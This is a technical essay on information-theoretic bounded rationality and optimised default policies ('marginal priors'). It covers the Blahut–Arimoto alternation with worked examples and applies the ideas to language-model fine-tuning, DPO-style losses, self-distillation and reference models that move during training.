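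The connection gives the KL term a more literal meaning than it has for a single decision. It is the minimum capacity a channel needs to carry information about the situation to whatever chooses the action. Shannon's minimum assumes that the sender can encode long runs of symbols together, so an agent that must act on each situation as it arrives may need more. The term does not measure how much computation a decision takes. An agent deciding whether a large number is prime has two possible actions, so the mutual information between situation and action is at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, however long the calculation takes.

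In economics, the same objective is the basis of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed to explain why economic variables respond slowly to news. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) describes an agent that loses utility by acquiring information about the state of the world. This agent has no default to depart from. The marginal distribution of its actions appears in the solution because mutual information is defined using it.

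### Two equations in place of a formula

For a given default, the best policy in each situation is the tilted policy. For given policies, the best default is their average. The joint optimum has to satisfy both conditions:

π(y|x) = π0(y) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

π0(y) = Σ p(x) · π(y|x).

The two equations depend on each other, so they usually have no closed-form solution. Changing the policy in one situation also changes the default in all the others, but the first equation needs no correction for this. The marginal already minimises the average divergence, so a small change in the default has no first-order effect on the penalty.

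The standard way to solve the equations is to alternate between them:

1. Choose a starting default that gives every action some probability.
2. Compute the tilted policy for each situation from the current default.
3. Replace the default with the average of these policies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the default stops changing.

Step 2 finds the best policies for the current default and step 3 finds the best default for the current policies, so neither step can lower the objective. The procedure is a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from information theory. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) proves that it converges to an optimum at a rate proportional to one over the number of rounds.

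The loop cannot get stuck at an inferior solution because the objective is concave in the default. Once each policy is the best response to the default, the average free energy is λ times the average of log Z(x). Z(x) is linear in the default and the logarithm is concave, so mixing two defaults gives a value at least as high as the average of their values. In bounded decision theory, this value is the highest average free energy that an agent with default π0 can achieve. That is an economic interpretation of this function of the marginal, which Engh describes as lacking a clear one.

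Genewein and Braun write that the loop converges to a unique maximum. The maximum value is unique, but Engh points out that several defaults may reach it. For instance, if two actions earn the same reward in every situation, the agent can divide probability between them in any way.

### Two specialists and a generalist

Genewein and Braun illustrate the theory with two equally frequent tasks and four actions.

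| Action | Reward in task 1 | Reward in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Useless action | 0 | 0 |

An agent that knows the task would ideally use the matching specialist, but its action would then reveal which task it faces. The generalist's action reveals nothing about the task, but it earns less reward.

With λ = 1, the loop starts from a uniform default. In task 1, the exponential weights of the four actions are 2.718, 1, 2.014 and 1, which normalise to a policy of (0.404, 0.149, 0.299, 0.149). The policy for task 2 swaps the first two numbers, so averaging the two policies gives a new default of (0.276, 0.276, 0.299, 0.149). After a second round, the default is (0.289, 0.289, 0.339, 0.084). The probability of the useless action falls quickly, but that of the generalist rises slowly. Each round multiplies the odds of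 the generalist against the two specialists combined by only 1.083, so these odds take 67 rounds to reach 99 to 1.

The example is simple enough to solve without the loop. The optimal default gives nothing to the useless action, since the generalist earns more in both tasks. It can also treat the specialists equally, because mixing any default with its mirror image cannot lower the objective. Let g be the probability of the generalist and (1 − g)/2 that of each specialist. Then Z is the same in both tasks:

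Z = (1 − g) · (e^(1/λ) + 1)/2 + g · e^(0.7/λ).

This is a straight line in g, so its maximum is at one end. With g = 0, the agent's default is to choose a specialist at random, and its free energy is λ log((e^(1/λ) + 1)/2). With g = 1, it always uses the generalist, for a free energy of 0.7. The switch between them comes where

λ log( (e^(1/λ) + 1)/2 ) = 0.7,

which gives λ ≈ 0.555. The specialists are better below this value and the generalist is better above it. At λ = 0.5, for example, the specialists have a free energy of 0.717, and at λ = 1 they have only 0.620.

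Behaviour changes abruptly at the switch. Just below it, the agent chooses the right specialist 85.8 percent of the time, for a mean reward of 0.858 and a mutual information of 0.285 nats. Just above it, the mean reward is 0.7 and the mutual information is zero. The agent gives up 0.158 units of reward to reduce the mutual information by 0.285 nats, or 0.555 units per nat.

Genewein and Braun found this switch numerically at about 0.55, where the entropy of the default jumped to 1.585 bits, which means that three actions were equally likely. The straight line explains how this can happen. At exactly the switching value, every g gives the same Z, so every mixture of the two solutions is optimal. A loop that starts with equal probabilities removes only the useless action at this point and keeps the specialists and the generalist equally likely. The even three-way split therefore comes from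 the starting default, and other starting points would produce other mixtures.

### What a high λ does to each default

As λ approaches zero, an agent takes the best action in each situation whether its default is fixed or optimised, provided that a fixed default does not rule that action out. Leibfried and Braun (2016), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, show that the two kinds of agent behave differently as λ grows without limit. An agent with a fixed default follows it, however poor it is, while an agent with an optimised default takes the single action with the highest average reward across all situations.

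In the two-task example, a fixed uniform default earns (1 + 0 + 0.7 + 0)/4 = 0.425 in this limit, while the optimised default earns 0.7.

| λ | Fixed uniform default: mean reward | Free energy | Optimised default: mean reward | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.905 | 0.726 | 0.982 | 0.831 |
| 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.606 | 0.881 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 0.613 | 0.521 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
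| very large | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

With the optimised default, the agent reaches its limit at λ = 0.555 and raising λ further changes nothing, whereas with the fixed default it only approaches its limit and still responds to the task at every finite λ. More generally, if there are finitely many actions and situations, rewards are bounded, and one action, y*, has a higher average reward than any other, then an agent with an optimised default ignores the situation above some finite λ. Always taking y* is optimal if, for every other action y, the average over situations of exp((r(x, y) − r(x, y*))/λ) is at most 1. When λ is large, that average is close to 1 plus the difference in average reward between y and y* divided by λ. The difference is negative, so the condition holds once λ is large enough.

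An optimised default is best only for the λ, the rewards and the frequencies that produced it. Suppose the agent settles on the generalist at λ = 1 and freezes this default, and λ then falls to 0.1. Its free energy stays at 0.7, because the specialists have zero probability under the default and so keep zero probability whatever their reward. Even a uniform default would give 0.866 at the new λ, and a newly optimised one 0.931.

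### Actions that disappear

Tilting a fixed default never removes an action at any λ above zero, but an optimised default can rule actions out altogether. Combining the two equations shows why. One round of the loop multiplies the default probability of action y by

A(y) = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

At the optimum, A(y) equals 1 for each action in use, since its probability has stopped changing. Engh proves that a default is optimal exactly when this condition holds and A(y) is at most 1 for every other action. In the two-task example at λ = 0.5, A at the optimum is 1 for the specialists, 0.967 for the generalist and 0.238 for the useless action, but A can differ earlier in the loop. From a uniform default, the generalist's probability first rises from 0.25 to 0.31 over two rounds, because the useless action loses probability quickly. The generalist's probability then falls in every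 round, and it and the useless action's probability reach zero only in the limit.

An action can drop out of the default policy even if it is the best one for some situation. Above the switch, the agent drops both specialists, although each would earn the highest possible reward in its own task. Economists call the remaining actions the consideration set. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) explains that the model can therefore account for people who choose among a few options and never consider the rest. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) proves that with n possible states of the world, some optimal rule uses at most n actions, so two tasks never require more than two actions, even if millions are available.

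A second example from Genewein and Braun shows that the agent also drops actions with no loss of reward. Here an action is a pattern of black and white cells on a three-by-three grid, and there are three tasks:

- In the first, the reward is the number of black cells, but only if at least one row and one column are entirely white. Nine patterns earn the maximum of 4.
- In the second, every pattern with exactly four black cells earns 4, and all others earn nothing. There are 126 such patterns, including the nine that are best in the first task.
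- In the third, a pattern with an even number of black cells earns that number, and all others earn nothing. Nine patterns earn the maximum of 8.

At λ = 0.1, the agent takes a best action in every task. In the second task, 126 patterns are tied for best, but the agent uses only the nine that it also uses in the first. A fixed uniform default would make all 126 equally likely, since tied actions keep their relative weights. If the tasks are equally frequent, using all 126 would give a mutual information of 1.011 nats, and using only the shared nine reduces it to 0.637. The agent then behaves the same way in the first two tasks. At λ = 10, it uses the same nine patterns in all three tasks, earning 4 in the third instead of 8.

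Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, build several levels of abstraction into a recommender system. A shopper has bought one of 13 items, and the system can suggest a matching accessory for a utility of 3, the bestseller in the item's category for 2.2, or the bestseller in a broader category for 1.6. If the items are equally frequent, always suggesting the matching accessory requires 2.565 nats of mutual information, distinguishing only the four categories requires 1.378, and distinguishing only the two broad categories requires 0.690. A higher λ therefore favours broader recommendations. The agent forms categories without being told to because the utilities reward the same suggestion for related items.

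### Learning the default from experience

The alternating loop computes a reward for every action in every situation. That is a strange requirement for an agent that supposedly lacks the resources for such a search. Genewein and Braun acknowledge that their framework leaves out the resources needed to find the default.

Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, replace the loop with learning from samples. Their agent meets a situation, chooses an action by rejection sampling from its default, then adjusts the default's parameters to make that action slightly more likely next time. On average, these adjustments follow the gradient of λ times the average of log Z(x), the quantity that the optimal default maximises. The agent doesn't need to compute Z(x) or know how often each situation occurs, as long as it meets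 situations at their usual frequencies.

Grau-Moya and Braun tested the method on five situations and ten actions with random utilities between 0 and 1. The learned default approached the one that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes. As it improved, average utility rose and the agent needed fewer draws per decision. Agents with a lower λ took longer to learn and needed more draws. Grau-Moya and Braun describe the default as changing on a slow time scale, while the agent deliberates about each situation on a fast one. They suggest that human decision-making may work similarly, but the simulation does not test this.

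The default with the lowest average divergence does not always require the fewest draws, so the drop in the number of draws is not guaranteed. Suppose there are two situations, with frequencies 0.8 and 0.2, and two actions, each right in one situation and wrong in the other. Suppose also that λ is so small that the agent accepts only the right action. The marginal prior is (0.8, 0.2). An action with probability q takes 1/q draws on average to find, so the agent needs 0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2 = 2 draws per decision. A default of (2/3, 1/3) would need only 1.8 draws, although its average divergence is 0.544 nats instead of 0.500. The optimal prior maximises the average logarithm of the acceptance rate, although Genewein and Braun describe it as maximising the average rate itself. Always proposing the action that is right 80 percent of the time would give the highest average rate, but an agent with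 that default would search forever in the other situation.

### When actions change which situations occur

So far the frequencies p(x) have been independent of the agent's actions, but in a sequential problem each action affects the states that the agent meets later. The marginal prior is still the default from which a given policy diverges least on average, with each state weighted by how often that policy visits it. But changing the policy also changes these weights. Leibfried and Grau-Moya avoid this difficulty by assuming that the distribution of states does not depend on the policy, and their convergence proof relies on this assumption. They also built a learning algorithm on the theory and tested it on simulated robots. It was competitive with other methods, and on a four-legged robot called Ant it outperformed soft actor-critic, a leading method at the time that implicitly uses a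 fixed uniform default.

*On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) drops the assumption for a class of problems that can be analysed exactly. A controller steers a system whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise. It minimises quadratic penalties on the state and the input, plus λ times the KL divergence of its policy from a default that ignores the state. The default is a normal distribution that the controller optimises together with the policy. *Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2025) had already derived both steps of the alternating loop in closed form for such systems.

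A version with one number and one decision shows the main effect. Let the state x have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and let the reward be −(y − x)²/2, so that the best action is to match the state. If the default is normal with mean 0 and variance v, then the tilted policy is normal too, with mean x · v/(v + λ) and variance vλ/(v + λ). Averaging this policy over all states gives a distribution with variance

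σ²v²/(v + λ)² + vλ/(v + λ).

The optimal default must equal this average. Setting the expression equal to v and simplifying gives v = σ² − λ if λ is below σ². Otherwise the only solution is v = 0. For σ² = 1, the policies are as follows.

| λ | Uniform default: mean action | Variance | Optimised default: mean action | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | x | 0.25 | 0.75x | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | x | 0.5 | 0.5x | 0.25 |
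| 0.75 | x | 0.75 | 0.25x | 0.188 |
| 1 or more | x | λ | 0 | 0 |

With a uniform default, the action becomes more random as λ rises, but on average it still matches the state. With an optimised default, the randomness first rises and then falls, and from λ = 1 onwards the agent always chooses zero. The mutual information between state and action is ½ log(σ²/λ) below λ = 1 and zero from there on.

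Enami and Kashima prove that the full problem has the same two regimes. If λ is low enough, every optimal policy is random and responds to the state. If λ is high enough, the unique optimal policy is deterministic and ignores the state. They give sufficient conditions for each regime, checkable from the system's parameters, but some values of λ may satisfy neither. For those values, the controller may respond to the state in some directions of the input and not in others. The mutual information between the state and the input never increases with λ, even though the policy's randomness may. This is useful if the state is private and an eavesdropper can see the input, because the mutual information measures how much the input reveals about the state.

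The alternating loop has a weaker guarantee here than in the one-step problem. It approaches the set of defaults that another round would leave unchanged, and some of these may not be optimal. But Enami and Kashima show that, under the conditions for high λ, the loop converges to the optimum, in which the controller does nothing.

They ran the loop on an unstable system with a two-dimensional state over five time steps. In one direction, deviations grow by about 17 percent per step if uncorrected. At λ = 10⁻⁶, the default kept a positive variance throughout. At λ = 1 and λ = 100, it could remain random in one direction while collapsing in the other. At λ = 10⁴, its variance shrank towards zero at every step, and the optimal controller lets the deviations grow because any correction would have to depend on the state.

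## What a marginal prior would mean for a language model

A marginal prior is an average, so it depends on what one averages over. Genewein and Braun averaged over everything their agent could observe, which in their examples was only the task it faced. A language model receives a prompt, and it may also have information about the user, the task or the reward that applies. A default policy could use all of this, only the prompt, or none of it, and each choice leads to a different penalty.

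### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a model receives two prompts equally often, one asking for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Italy, and always answers correctly. The best default that ignores the prompt is the average of the policy over the two prompts, which gives "Paris" and "Rome" half the time each. The correct answer to each prompt has a probability of 1 under the policy and 1/2 under the default, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats. This is also the mutual information between prompt and response, because the answer identifies the prompt.

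A model that answered "Paris" to both prompts would not diverge from its own average. A model that gives relevant answers incurs the penalty, because those answers have to depend on the question.

The problem grows with the number of questions. With 195 countries instead of two, the divergence of a model that always names the right capital is log 195, or 5.27 nats. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and a vague reply that suits every question ("a large city in that country") 0.3. At λ = 0.2 and with two countries, the optimal agent names the right capital 99.3 percent of the time. With 195 countries and the same λ and rewards, it gives the vague reply to every question, because naming capitals would give a free energy of only 0.113, compared with 0.3 for the vague reply.

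A default that ignores the situation can still be useful outside language modeling. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* describes agents that explore three-dimensional environments with 648 possible actions. They did better with a learned default that took no input than with a uniform one. The learned default moved forward about 70 percent of the time and backward about 10 percent. Moving forward is a good guess in most mazes, but the most common answer to other questions is rarely a good answer to a new one.

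The reference model in fine-tuning receives the same prompt as the policy. Suppose it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 when asked for the capital of France. A policy that always answers "Paris" to that prompt then has a divergence of only 0.010 nats on it. If the same holds for "Rome" and Italy, and the two prompts are equally likely, the policy's answers carry 0.693 nats of information about the prompts. The average divergence from a default that ignores the prompt is always at least the mutual information between prompts and responses. The average divergence from an ordinary reference model can be lower, so the KL penalty in fine-tuning does not measure or limit that mutual information.

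A few training methods use a reference that does not depend on the prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a variant of DPO that replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution and adds a supervised loss on the preferred responses. But a uniform default is not a marginal prior, because every policy that gives exactly one response to each prompt has the same divergence from the uniform distribution, whether or not the responses are relevant.

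### When the default can use the prompt

Suppose instead that the default can depend on the prompt, and that a developer optimises it together with the policy for a single reward. For any policy π(y|x), the default with the smallest divergence is then π(y|x) itself, which makes the divergence zero. Only the expected reward remains in the objective, so the best policy gives only the highest-scoring responses, whatever the value of λ.

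The alternating loop reaches this result in steps. In the three-response example at λ = 1, the first round produces the usual tilted policy. If the developer makes that policy the new default and tilts again, the result is the same as tilting the original reference once with λ = 0.5. After k rounds, the policy matches a single tilt with λ = 1/k, and after ten rounds the best response has a probability above 0.999. The penalty applies at full strength in every round, but λ only determines how fast the policy moves toward the best response.

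This outcome would be ideal for a bounded agent, which could act from habit because it had already worked out what to do in every situation. A developer with an unreliable reward model, however, would lose the protection the penalty was meant to give. The original reference model held information about sensible text that did not come from the reward, but the optimised default keeps only what the reward favours. Developers who update the reference model during training partly reproduce this outcome.

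*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* gives the same reason for hiding information from the default, which could otherwise copy the agent's policy. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a moving target. A default that depended only on the state of the robot's body improved learning more than a default that was an old copy of the robot's policy.

### Hiding one variable from the default

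A default can avoid both problems if it depends on the prompt but not on some further variable u, such as the type of user, the task or the reward function. The policy is then π(y|x, u) and the default is π0(y|x). Let p(u|x) be the frequency of u among the cases with prompt x, and average the policies for that prompt:

m(y|x) = Σ p(u|x) · π(y|x, u),

where the sum runs over the values of u. Splitting the log-ratio at m(y|x), as for the marginal prior, and averaging over u, over the policy's responses and over prompts gives

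average KL(π ‖ π0) = I(Y; U | X) + average KL(m ‖ π0).

The first term on the right is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much a response reveals about u to someone who already knows the prompt. The default affects only the other term, which is zero when π0(y|x) equals m(y|x). The best default is therefore the average over u for each prompt, and the remaining penalty is λ · I(Y; U | X).

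With this default, the penalty applies only where the model responds differently to the same prompt for different values of u. Answering "Paris" to a question about France adds nothing to the penalty if the model gives every user the same answer. The default also reflects whatever the prompt reveals about u, because it weights the policy for each value of u by how often that value occurs with that prompt. A question full of medical jargon would give more weight to the policy for doctors.

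Suppose beginners and specialists both ask "How do vaccines work?", and the policy has access to a profile that identifies the type of user. A plain answer has a reward of 1 for beginners and 0 for specialists, and a technical answer has the opposite rewards. At λ = 0.5, optimising the policy and the default together gives the following results.

| Share of beginners | Default: plain answer | Beginners who get the plain answer | Specialists who get the technical answer | I(Y; U \| X) (nats) |
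|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0.328 |
| 30% | 0.237 | 69.7% | 96.0% | 0.246 |
| 20% | 0.106 | 46.7% | 98.4% | 0.135 |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

As beginners become rarer, the default moves away from the plain answer that suits them, so giving that answer requires a larger divergence from the default. Once their share is below 1/(1 + exp(1/λ)), which is 11.9 percent here, the optimal policy always gives beginners the technical answer, even though it can identify them. By contrast, if a frozen reference model gave the plain answer 10 percent of the time, the tilted policy at the same λ would still give it to 45.1 percent of beginners.

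Whether to penalise dependence on u depends on what u stands for. If u is the user's political opinion, the penalty discourages the model from telling people what they want to hear, but if u is a set of instructions, it discourages the model from following them. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) instead trains a model to increase the conditional mutual information between written principles and its responses to a query, so that a reader should be able to tell from the responses which principles applied.

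### Informed teachers and uninformed students

Self-distillation, in which one language model acts as both teacher and student, is already close to this arrangement. Both see the same problem, but the teacher's prompt also includes extra information, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, so it takes the place of the default. But the developer deploys the student, whereas a bounded agent acts on its informed policy.

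Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the average divergence of the teacher from the student equals the divergence of the average teacher from the student, plus the conditional mutual information between the next token and the teacher's extra information. Training the student can remove only the first term. In their experiment, the divergence fell briefly and then levelled off near its starting value, but it kept falling when they used an external teacher that had no extra information.

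But the student did not settle at the average. Its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined, and it increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. Yang and colleagues point out that the average update is the same as it would be for matching the average teacher, but each update also pulls the student towards one solution. They think these pulls build up until the student learns to associate problems with their hidden solutions.

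Their theorem assumes that the solution is uncertain given the problem. But each training problem comes with one solution, so a network large enough to memorise the pairs could predict the hidden solution from the prompt. The conditional mutual information would then be zero on the training set, and the student could copy the teacher just as an unrestricted default copies the policy. A developer who wants to hide u from the default must therefore choose a variable that even a model that has seen the training data cannot predict from the prompt.

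Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the same result and examine where the divergence between teacher and student comes from. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, 55.0 percent of the divergence came from a difference in prompt formatting, 15.4 percent from the block that introduced the solution and its instructions, and 29.6 percent from the content of the solution. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the content's share was 17.3 percent. A difference that is the same for every solution adds nothing to the mutual information, and a student can learn it.

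The divergence is also a poor guide to how useful the hidden information is. Hossain and colleagues cut off the smaller student's attempts partway and let both the teacher and the student continue them. On attempts that had originally failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77 percent of the time and the student 37 percent. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 percent. The solution helped far more on the failed attempts, yet the average divergence was lower on those attempts (0.181 versus 0.274).

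*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the average contains none of the teacher's skill. A response is a string of bits, and it is correct if all the bits are the same. The student chooses each bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's attempt and repeats it throughout, so it always succeeds. The student's earlier bits give no information about the last one. The teacher's next bit, averaged over the possible values of that last bit, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The student already chooses its bits this way, so training changes nothing.

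A marginal prior over whole responses would not fail in this way. Half of the teacher's responses are all zeros and half are all ones, so a student can reproduce this mixture and always succeed by choosing the first bit at random and repeating it. The failure in *PAST* comes from averaging the teacher's next bit after prefixes that the student wrote, whereas the marginal prior averages the responses that the informed policy would write.

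*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to optimising a policy and its default together. The teacher maximises reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the student, while the student learns from the teacher's output. The teacher's extra information came from a stronger model's successful attempts. On travel planning and simulated customer service tasks, using the current student as the default worked much better than using the fixed base model.

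When Penaloza and colleagues alternated between training the teacher and the student, they struggled to keep the two from collapsing onto each other. Such a collapse need not be a failure of training, since in the vaccine example the optimal policy ignores the hidden variable above some value of λ. Their experiments do not show whether the collapse was a training failure or the optimal outcome. Their final method updates both roles at once in a shared network. With Qwen3-8B, its student outperformed models that had learned from the stronger model's full reasoning. This result is not specific evidence for the marginal prior, because the student also learned directly from the reward.

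### A preference loss from mutual information

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, apply the theory of the marginal prior to language models directly. They start from the penalised objective with a default ζ(y) that does not depend on the prompt:

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · average KL( π(y|x) ‖ ζ(y) ).

Optimising ζ turns the penalty into λ times the mutual information between prompt and response, as in the capitals example. They then set this optimisation aside, treat ζ as given and repeat DPO's derivation with ζ in place of the reference model. The resulting loss is

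−log σ( λ · log [ π(y1|x)/ζ(y1) ] − λ · log [ π(y2|x)/ζ(y2) ] ),

where y1 is the preferred response and y2 the rejected one. From this loss they recover eight existing methods by choosing a different ζ for each.

| Method | What it does | Prior that recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Compares the policy with a frozen reference model | π0(y\|x) |
| DICE | Repeats DPO in rounds | The policy from the previous round |
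| R-DPO | Discourages long responses | π0(y\|x), adjusted for length |
| TDPO | Adds a KL constraint for each token | π0(y\|x), adjusted by the KL divergence between π0 and π at each token |
| SimPO | Uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model | A power of π(y\|x), adjusted for whether the response was preferred |

Every one of these priors depends on the prompt, although the derivation began with a ζ that does not. The connection to mutual information relies on that independence, because the best prompt-independent prior is the marginal, which leaves a penalty on mutual information. If the prior can depend on the prompt, the best choice is the policy itself, and no penalty remains. DPO's reference model is neither of these optima, so recovering DPO does not show that DPO penalises mutual information.

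Some of the priors also contain the policy that the method is training. The formula for the tilted policy assumes that the default stays fixed while the policy varies, so these methods need a separate justification. The prior for SimPO depends on whether a response won its comparison, so it cannot describe how an agent behaves before it considers the case at hand. Tutunov and colleagues also have to assume that no response wins one comparison and loses another for the same prompt.

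The framework allows so much freedom in choosing ζ that it can reproduce almost any loss that compares two responses. If a loss compares the scores h(x, y1) and h(x, y2) inside σ, setting ζ proportional to π(y|x) · exp(−h(x, y)/λ) reproduces it exactly. For example, if h is minus the number of tokens in the response, the resulting "preference loss" does not depend on the policy, so training on it would do nothing. The framework is a convenient common notation, but we learn little about a method from knowing that it fits.

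Tutunov and colleagues also argue for optimising ζ together with the policy, because the lowest joint loss is no higher than the lowest loss for any fixed ζ. The inequality holds because minimising over more variables can never raise the minimum. But the loss measures how well the ratio of policy to prior fits the human choices, so it can fall without the policy improving.

Suppose λ = 1 and the policy gives a preferred and a rejected response equal probability. With an even prior, the loss is 0.693. If the prior gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.99, the loss drops to 0.010, even though the policy still gives both equal probability. Choosing the prior to minimise this loss therefore moves it towards rejected responses, whereas the marginal prior follows the responses the policy gives.

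A ζ that does not depend on the prompt would prevent this in the capitals example, because "Paris" is the preferred answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to the other. But longer responses rarely appear with more than one prompt, so a flexible ζ could still learn which responses people had rejected. Tutunov and colleagues report no experiments and leave the comparison with existing methods to later work.

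*InfoPO* (2025) gives a different information-theoretic account of DPO, in which DPO maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between a response and the label that marks it as preferred, conditional on the prompt. This account is compatible with a penalty on mutual information between prompt and response, because the two quantities involve different variables. A description of DPO in terms of mutual information therefore needs to specify the variables.

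### Is a pretrained model already a marginal prior?

Pretraining might seem to produce a marginal prior without anyone setting out to make one. Think of each piece of training text as coming from a source s, such as a particular author or kind of document. Because pretraining minimises the KL divergence from human writing to the model, it also minimises the average divergence of the individual sources from the model, which is in the same position as the default. By the same identity as before, the best model is the average

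π0(y|x) = Σ p(s|x) · p(y|x, s),

where p(y|x, s) is the probability that source s continues x with y. Pretraining therefore performs the step of the alternating loop that updates the default, with human writers in place of the policies.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the result as a Bayesian mixture. As the prompt grows, the model gives more weight to the sources likely to have written it. They caution that limited data, imperfect training or too small a network can keep a real model from reaching this ideal. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) similarly treats training text as the work of agents with different beliefs and styles, and proposes that the more truthful agents form a cluster.

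*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretrained models match the distribution of human dialogue. If they do, they should assign human text about the same probability as their own output. This was nearly true of pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but their instruction-tuned versions assigned human text much lower probability than their own output. The result supports the claim that pretrained models approximate an average over writers, but it does not show that they represent the writers separately, because any model with the right overall probabilities would pass the test.

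The marginal prior for fine-tuning averages the policies that earn high reward, weighted by how often each type of user sends the prompt. It would match the pretrained model only by coincidence, because pretraining averages what writers would have put next, weighted by how much they wrote.

Suppose a pretrained model answers a medical question with a plain correct answer 30% of the time, a technical correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Fine-tuning is meant to produce a policy that always gives beginners the plain answer and specialists the technical one. If the two groups are equally large, the marginal, which is the average of the policies for the two groups, gives each correct answer probability 0.5 and wrong answers probability 0. The policies' average divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats, from the marginal and 1.753 nats from the pretrained model. The extra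 1.060 nats arise because the pretrained model gives probability to wrong answers and gives plain answers a higher probability than technical ones. Using the marginal as the default would remove this part of the penalty while leaving the fine-tuned policy's responses the same.

A developer could estimate the excess for a real model by training a policy for each type of user, sampling responses from the mixture m of these policies, and averaging log[m(y|x)/π0(y|x)]. To measure the distance from a jointly optimal default, the developer would also have to re-optimise the policies, because which policies are worth their penalty depends on the default.

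Prompting alone may not turn the pretraining average into the one that fine-tuning needs. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the new task, half the coins came up heads 20 percent of the time and the other half 80 percent. After ten heads in a row, an ideal predictor for the original coins assigns another head a probability of 11/12 (0.917), while one for the new coins assigns it 0.800.

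The original training had covered both kinds of coin, but no prompt made the network predict the mixture optimally. A prompt that is evidence for one kind of coin is evidence against the other, so it cannot leave the network split between exactly those two. Prompts made of arbitrary numerical vectors also failed, but changing the network's weights worked. These networks were tiny and their data simple, but the example shows that a default can contain every component of the desired average and still need further training to combine them in the right proportions.

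The usual reference model has had some of that training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* notes that it has typically gone through supervised fine-tuning. Ideally, that stage again produces an average over sources, which are now the people or models that wrote the example answers. This average is closer to a marginal prior for an assistant, because the sources were at least trying to help. It would match the marginal prior only if the example answers already had the proportions that the optimal policies produce.

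## Reference models that move during training

Many developers change the reference model during training. Some replace it with a recent copy of the policy every few hundred steps, some move it slowly towards the policy by averaging, and some penalise divergence from whichever checkpoint generated the training data. A short calculation shows that a moving reference mainly weakens the penalty, even though copying the policy into the reference resembles one half of the alternating solution for an optimal prior, which optimises the default along with the policy.

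### Repeated rounds act like one round with a smaller λ

Suppose that a developer solves the penalised objective exactly, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats this with the same reward and the same λ. Let πₖ be the policy after k rounds. Each round tilts the previous policy:

πₖ(y) = πₖ₋₁(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Zₖ.

Substituting this formula into itself until only the original reference remains gives

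πₖ(y) = π0(y) · exp(k · r(y)/λ) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₖ).

The denominator is the same for every response. Since the probabilities add up to one, it must equal the normalising constant for a single tilt of π0 with coefficient λ/k. So k rounds with coefficient λ, each anchored to the previous policy, give the same policy as one round with coefficient λ/k anchored to the original reference.

In the three-response example at λ = 1, the second round multiplies the first round's probabilities, (0.400, 0.389, 0.211), by 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Renormalising gives (0.133, 0.350, 0.517), the same tilted policy as a single round at λ = 0.5. If the rounds use different coefficients, the reciprocals of the coefficients add, so a round at λ = 1 followed by one at λ = 0.5 matches a single round at λ = 1/3.

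Divergence from the latest reference understates how far the policy has moved from the original reference. In the example, the first round moves the policy 0.252 nats and the second 0.280 nats, but the final policy is 1.106 nats from the original reference. A hundred rounds at λ = 50 would end at the same policy, but their separate divergences would add up to only about 0.010 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues also let the constraint change during training, but they changed λ and kept the reference fixed. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on fine-tuning, a controller raised λ when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, by at most 2 percent per update. This keeps the total divergence from the original model near the target, whereas a fixed λ with a moving reference sets no target for total divergence.

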